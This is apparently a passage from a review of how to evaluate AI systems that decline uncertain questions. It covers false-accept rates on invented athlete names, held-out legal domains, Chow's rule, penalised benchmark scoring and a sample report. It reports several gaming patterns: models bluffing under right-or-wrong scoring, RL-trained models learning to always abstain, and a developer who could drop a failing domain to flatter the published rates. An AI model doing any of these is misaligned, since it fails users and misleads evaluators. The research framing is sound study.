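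In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) used more tempting items. He asked four Polish language models to say in one sentence who certain athletes were. Of the 126 names, 42 belonged to famous athletes, 42 belonged to real but obscure ones, and 42 were plausible inventions, such as "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles the name of the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Each model was asked about each name five times. The 2,520 responses included only two refusals and one hedged reply. The models therefore answered at least 838 of the 840 questions about invented athletes, a false-accept rate of more than 99%.

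Brzezinka also checked the models' internal activity, just before they began to answer, for signs that a name was familiar. One measure was how concentrated the activity was across the network's units. The table shows how often this measure correctly ranked a famous athlete above an invented one, where chance is 50%. It also shows how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five answers, according to a lenient grader and a strict one.

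| Model size (parameters) | Famous ranked above invented | All five answers right, lenient grader | All five answers right, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 95% | 6 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 98% | 16 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 96% | 24 of 42 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 97% | 33 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activity distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model's answers about famous people were rarely reliable. It often identified an athlete correctly and then added a championship the athlete never won. For famous people, neither this measure nor a classifier trained on the models' activity reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

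A designer could use the familiarity signal to decide when the model should answer. If the signal worked perfectly, the largest model would accept all 42 famous names and decline the other 84, giving it a false-accept rate of 0% on invented names. But it would also accept nine famous athletes whom it doesn't describe reliably, even under the lenient grader. Because it would never decline a famous name, its false-accept rate among famous names would be 100%. An evaluator who tested only with invented names would miss these errors. The equivalent mistake in maritime law would be to test only with fictitious treaties and leave out real ones that the system has only partly learned.

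The study's instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals. But it doesn't fully explain the lack of them, because Gemma 4, a control model with 12 billion parameters, received the same instruction and refused in all five attempts to describe 24 of the 42 invented athletes.

### What exactly transferred

If all three premises hold, something transferred, but the evaluator may still not know what. Reynolds approaches this through a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

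Test results raise the same difficulty in a less artificial form. The day counter may have learned only to add the notice period to the starting date, or it may also have learned to move weekend deadlines to the following Monday. If every deadline in the test falls on a weekday, both rules fit all its answers. Adding questions from tax, patent and family law won't help if those deadlines also fall on weekdays. One question with a notice period ending on a Sunday would distinguish the rules, even if it came from contract law.

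In Reynolds' example, success on a legal test might reflect general legal reasoning, an ability to answer questions from supplied text, or recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. These explanations imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires searching current law. Adding questions written under the same rules, or adding areas of law, may not show which explanation is right. Sampling more domains supports a stronger claim about other domains of the same kind, but it can't test the effect of a condition that all the sampled domains share.

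Scores that rise and fall together across domains are better evidence of a general ability than the number of domains alone. Reynolds cites an analysis of 591 models on 12 tests that found a strong common factor. But such patterns can change. In a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, the largest factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

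Reynolds recommends deciding what to hold out by looking at the claim.

| Claim | What the evaluator needs to test |
|---|---|
| The system can answer more questions of this type | Question templates that played no part in building it |
| Irrelevant changes don't affect it | A whole type of change that nobody used while tuning it |
| It can do a professional task | Real tasks, chosen by a written rule |
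| It will work in another office | The full procedure, in that office |
| It will still work in six months | Tasks from a later period |

A system can perform very differently on tasks that share a domain label. In an example with invented figures, Reynolds imagines a law firm whose lawyers review memos drafted by an AI application. Among the employment law memos, one of 200 about termination clauses still has a serious defect after review, compared with 18 of 200 about notice periods. Only the termination clause memos meet the firm's 3% limit. If the firm tested employment law as one domain, it would find an average defect rate of 4.75% and reject both uses. If it tested only termination clauses and assumed that the result held for all of employment law, it would approve both.

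Some vendors of legal research tools have made a similar inference. They advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieve material from trusted databases, but they had not tested the answers. Reynolds notes that Magesh and colleagues tested two leading vendors' tools and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

### When low coverage hides an ability

Low correct coverage in a new domain doesn't prove that nothing transferred, because the system may know answers that it declines to give. If the day counter's threshold were so strict that it accepted only five maritime questions, its correct coverage would be at most 5%, even if it could get 70 questions right. The evaluator can check for this by making the system answer every question. Gemma 4 may have had this problem in Brzezinka's study, since it refused in all five attempts to describe seven of the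 42 famous athletes. Without forced answers, nobody can tell whether it was too cautious or didn't know them.

The grader can also distort the result. The strict grader in that study marked answers wrong if they had been cut off at the length limit, and any verdict the software couldn't read also counted as wrong. The lenient grader accepted answers with harmless omissions or cut-off endings. The largest model's result was 19 athletes with the strict grader and 33 with the lenient one, a bigger difference than the one between the two largest models under the strict grader.

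According to Sunehag, the measured success rate minus the true rate equals the rate of false passes minus the rate of false fails. If a system answers 65 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader fails ten good answers and passes two bad ones, the measured rate is 57%. Equal numbers of the two errors cancel out, so a correct total doesn't prove that the grader is accurate. Failing a test shows inability only if every good answer would pass, and only for the prompts and computation the evaluator allowed.

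Sometimes a classifier fails to transfer because of how the questions are worded. Brzezinka trained classifiers to recognise familiar names in one category, such as athletes, and tested them on others. They worked well across athletes, writers and musicians but often did worse when cities were involved. Questions about people began with "Who is", and questions about cities with "What is". When Brzezinka used the same neutral wording for both, classifiers trained on writers recognised famous cities almost perfectly. Classifiers trained on cities still did somewhat worse on writers, so wording explained only part of the failure.

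An evaluator also needs to know that a capable system could pass, because when nothing passes, the results don't show whether the test is demanding or broken. Chen and colleagues' requirement that three programs agree could well reject good designs, since individual programs accept between 15% and 60% of leading pseudoknot designs. They therefore looked for something that could do better, and design procedures written by two language models did. On targets that both these procedures and the team's own system had solved according to the program used during design, an outside program confirmed 29.3% of the procedures' designs and 9.5% of the team's. The test could evidently detect a better system. However, the outside program may still share errors with the other two, because all three rely on the same data about how RNA bonds. The team also chose the two models from six in a way it says it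 can't fully audit.

Finally, a genuine method may apply to very few items. Sunehag describes a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 0 if it matches its right-hand neighbour and 1 if it doesn't. Predicting a cell after many steps normally takes a lot of work, but there is a shortcut when the number of steps is a power of two. After 1,024 steps, for example, a cell depends only on its own starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to the right. Suppose a system can use only this shortcut and declines whenever it doesn't directly apply. If an evaluator asks about every number of steps from 1 to 1,024, the system answers only 11 questions, all correctly. A lookup table with 11 stored answers would get the same score, but it couldn't answer for a new row of cells or for 2,048 steps.

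## Whether zero is the right target, and how to report the two numbers

Aiming for zero false accepts means treating one wrong answer as worse than any number of declined questions. Whether that makes sense depends on how much harm each does. Once someone has specified those harms, Chow's rule, from his 1970 paper, gives the best threshold.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, declining carries a penalty of d, and a right answer carries none. The expected penalty for answering is then the probability of being wrong, so a system should answer when that probability is at most d. If five declined questions are as bad as one wrong answer, d is 0.2, and the system should answer when it is at least 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability. It should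 answer whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%. The penalty for declining can also vary between items, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

When d is above zero, the best policy usually allows some false accepts. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being wrong on each of 100 questions. With d at 0.2, declining them all gives a total penalty of 20 and answering them all gives a penalty of about 10, so the better policy produces about ten wrong answers.

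The contract-law system gives five wrong answers and declines 50 questions, for a total penalty of 5 + 50d. The penalty would be 25 for answering everything and 100d for declining everything. The system therefore beats both alternatives when d is between 0.1 and 0.4. These limits are the error rates among the questions it accepts (5 of 50) and the questions it declines (20 of 50).

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and costs, which people usually don't know. It instead proposes limiting how often the system declines.

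The first objection is especially serious in a new domain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open language models. Moon used labelled questions from one trivia collection to convert the models' assessments of their own answers into probabilities, then applied a threshold of 0.75 to those probabilities on a second collection. The models answered 29% of the questions and, with errors weighted to match the threshold, did worse than if they had declined them all. When Moon swapped the collections, the threshold was too strict instead.

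### The case for zero

The first argument for a target of zero is that it makes base accuracy irrelevant, which helps in a new domain where nobody knows it. However, an owner can often estimate base accuracy by marking a small sample of forced answers. This requires far fewer labels than supporting a claim that the false-accept rate is close to zero.

A second argument is that some errors cause irreversible harm. Chow's rule adds up the losses from errors, so it treats ten errors as ten times as bad as one. This makes little sense if a single error could kill a patient or bankrupt a firm.

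One reply is that even a very large harm is finite. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold for accepting an answer from two differences in value. Let A be the benefit of declining a wrong answer instead of accepting it, and B the benefit of accepting a right answer instead of declining it. The system should accept an answer when the probability that it is right is above A/(A + B). If A is 9,999 times B, the threshold is 99.99%. It reaches 100% only if accepting a right answer has no benefit or accepting a wrong one is infinitely bad. Few people believe either, and declining can also do irreversible harm, for example when a patient needs an answer within the hour.

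The third argument is that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong, and readers check every answer and catch nine in ten of the errors. They miss errors in 1% of all answers. If the system improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong and the readers stop checking, they still miss errors in 1% of answers. But advertising zero false accepts would probably make readers stop even sooner, and then nobody would catch the errors that testing had missed. The system's owner could instead keep readers alert by mixing known wrong answers into the ones they review.

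### The case against zero

The most obvious drawback of a strict target is the loss of useful answers. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that judges whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The checker had to decline 51% of cases to keep its error rate within a certified limit, even though that limit was above zero. Defenders of a zero target can reply that a declined case isn't lost if someone else can handle it.

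Rejecting more questions moves work to people, who also make mistakes. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the contract-law system's accepted questions from 50 to 20, and the system answers all 20 correctly. People now have to answer 30 more questions, including the five the system got wrong. If they get more than five of those 30 wrong, the total number of errors goes up. People can often look things up or ask for missing facts, which may favor a target of zero, but they are less able to do so when they have a backlog.

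A target of zero also rewards a system for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a database of fixed questions combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues in which models trained by reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could similarly end up always abstaining. Requiring a minimum coverage rules out that outcome, but may force the system to accept some risky items.

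Zero is a reasonable requirement where a reliable tool can verify each answer, as with multiplication. Elsewhere, a stated limit above zero is usually easier to defend, because a test of practical size can support it and whoever sets it has to weigh errors against lost answers.

### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or declined one, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why language models continue to bluff after training meant to stop it. They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a system has probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is

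c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is above t, so the scoring is equivalent to Chow's rule with d = 1 − t.

| t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering if 80% sure | Expected score from answering if 95% sure | Contract-law system's total on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19 | −4 | −450 |

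At t = 0.99, a system needs 99 right answers to make up for one wrong one. Zero tolerance is the limiting case of this scoring, because as t approaches 1, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit and a system should decline unless it is certain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, uses an equivalent scale that is easier to explain. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns t. With t = 1, a system that declined every question would get a perfect score.

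The *Nature* paper also tests four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per 100 questions and right answers from 49 to 42. The safer version therefore looks worse on accuracy alone, but when each error loses one point, the safeguard raises the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

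When the instructions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining everything.

### Objections, and use by 2026

One objection is that models may not follow the stated scoring. In Moon's tests at t = 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. The models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold, since raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 with that line in place changed the share by less than one percentage point. Moon tested small models on short factual questions, so this doesn't contradict the *Nature* result, but it shows that frequent abstention isn't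 evidence that a model is following the rule.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, about a rescaled version of the same scoring, that an incentive also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. A model that is 95% confident but right half the time will answer and lose points. Moon adds that a negative score alone can't show whether a model doesn't know the answers or chooses badly when to answer. Base accuracy, the true-accept rate and the false-accept rate can show which it is.

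Other objections concern realism. Real users rarely state a confidence target, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges, and the harm from an error depends on the situation. Overstating how much weight a lift can carry is worse than getting an acronym wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests products that answer questions from retrieved documents without disclosing the penalty for a wrong answer, which is four points, equivalent to t = 0.8. This measures how the products behave as sold, but the maker of a product designed for a different trade-off between wrong answers and unanswered questions could reasonably object to the result.

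By 2026, penalised scoring was used mainly in new and specialised tests. The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to t = 0.5. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models instructions with penalties of up to 100 points. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model to follow any stated target, which earlier researchers had failed to do.

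Kalai and colleagues wanted the established benchmarks to change, because developers compete on them. In 2025, nine of the ten they reviewed marked answers only as right or wrong, and none clearly gave credit for declining to answer. According to the 2026 paper, the vast majority of popular evaluations still mark answers this way.

### Three ways to rank systems

An evaluator can compare systems by their coverage at a fixed limit on false accepts, by their false-accept rate at a fixed coverage, or by a single penalised score. These methods can produce different rankings even when the systems judge the same items.

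Suppose two checkers judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 600 are sound and 400 are flawed. Each checker has a strict setting and a loose one.

| Checker and setting | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers accepted | Coverage | False-accept rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 240 | 4 | 24.4% | 1% | 236 | 204 |
| A, loose | 480 | 120 | 60% | 30% | 360 | −600 |
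| B, strict | 150 | 4 | 15.4% | 1% | 146 | 114 |
| B, loose | 540 | 60 | 60% | 15% | 480 | 0 |

With false accepts limited to 1%, A is better because it covers 24.4% of the answers, compared with 15.4% for B. At 60% coverage, B is better because it accepts half as many flawed answers. If each checker uses its better setting, B scores higher with a penalty of 1 (480, compared with 360 for A), and A scores higher with a penalty of 9 (204, compared with 114 for B). With a penalty of 99, both score below zero even at their strict settings, so declining every answer is better than using either checker.

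The right method depends on the use. A hospital with a firm safety limit needs the first. An office whose staff can review 40% of cases needs the second, since the system must handle the other 60%. The penalised score suits an owner who can say how many lost answers they would accept to avoid one error.

In a held-out domain, choosing a threshold that gives a 1% false-accept rate requires answers marked as correct or incorrect, but choosing one that gives 60% coverage does not. A penalised score can use the system's existing threshold.

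A single score can fail to show whether a system did better by answering more questions or by choosing better which ones to answer. At t = 0.5, Moon found that models scored higher with a threshold applied outside the model than with an instruction to answer or say "I abstain". But they answered 46% of the questions with the threshold and only 7% with the instruction. When Moon compared the two methods on equal numbers of answers, neither was clearly better at choosing which questions to answer, so the higher score probably came from answering more of them.

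Calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence differs from accuracy, is a poor substitute for any of the three. Subramani and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time. A confidence score of 50% on every answer has no calibration error, but it can't help anyone choose between answers. A score of 75% on every right answer and 25% on every wrong one separates them perfectly, yet it has a calibration error of 25 percentage points. Subramani and colleagues instead propose averaging a system's usefulness over all thresholds. They report separate averages for low, medium and high risk, since an owner usually cares about only one of these risk levels.

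### A sample report

The report below is for an invented system that answers legal questions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Home domains | Contract law and property law |
| Held-out domains | Five areas of law, which the evaluators listed before testing. The developer used no questions from them for training, prompts or thresholds |
| Overlap check | Lawyers wrote the questions after training ended, and the evaluators removed 14 near-copies of older ones |
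| Items the system should decline | Questions it gets wrong when it has to answer |
| Threshold | 0.80, which the developer fixed on 3 March using home questions. Held-out testing began on 10 March |
| Failures | Six timeouts, which count as declines. The system answered all six questions on a second run |
| Attempts | Two. An earlier version accepted 31 of the 402 questions it would get wrong. The second test used new questions |
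| Worst domain | Employment law, with a false-accept rate of 15% |

The counts for each domain follow, with 95% intervals for the false-accept rate. The coverage figures are accurate to within about seven percentage points.

| Domain | Accepted / all questions | Coverage | False accepts / questions it would get wrong | False-accept rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime | 88 / 200 | 44% | 4 / 80 | 5% | 1.4–12.3% |
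| Tax | 110 / 200 | 55% | 0 / 60 | 0% | 0–6.0% |
| Patent | 60 / 200 | 30% | 3 / 100 | 3% | 0.6–8.5% |
| Family | 120 / 200 | 60% | 1 / 50 | 2% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Employment | 70 / 200 | 35% | 15 / 100 | 15% | 8.6–23.5% |
| All five | 448 / 1,000 | 44.8% | 23 / 390 | 5.9% | none, because five domains are too few |

If the developer had promised a false-accept rate of at most 5% in every domain, the employment result would show that the promise was broken. The other four results would be too uncertain to show whether the rate was within the limit. This includes tax law, where 60 questions without a false accept are too few to confirm it.

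With a penalty of 9, the system scores 218 points over all 1,000 questions. In employment law it scores −80, so it would have done better there by declining every question. The developer might then withdraw the system from employment law and publish only the other four results, which would lower the overall false-accept rate to 2.8% (8 of 290). That figure would be a poor guide to the next unfamiliar area of law, where the results could easily resemble those in employment law.
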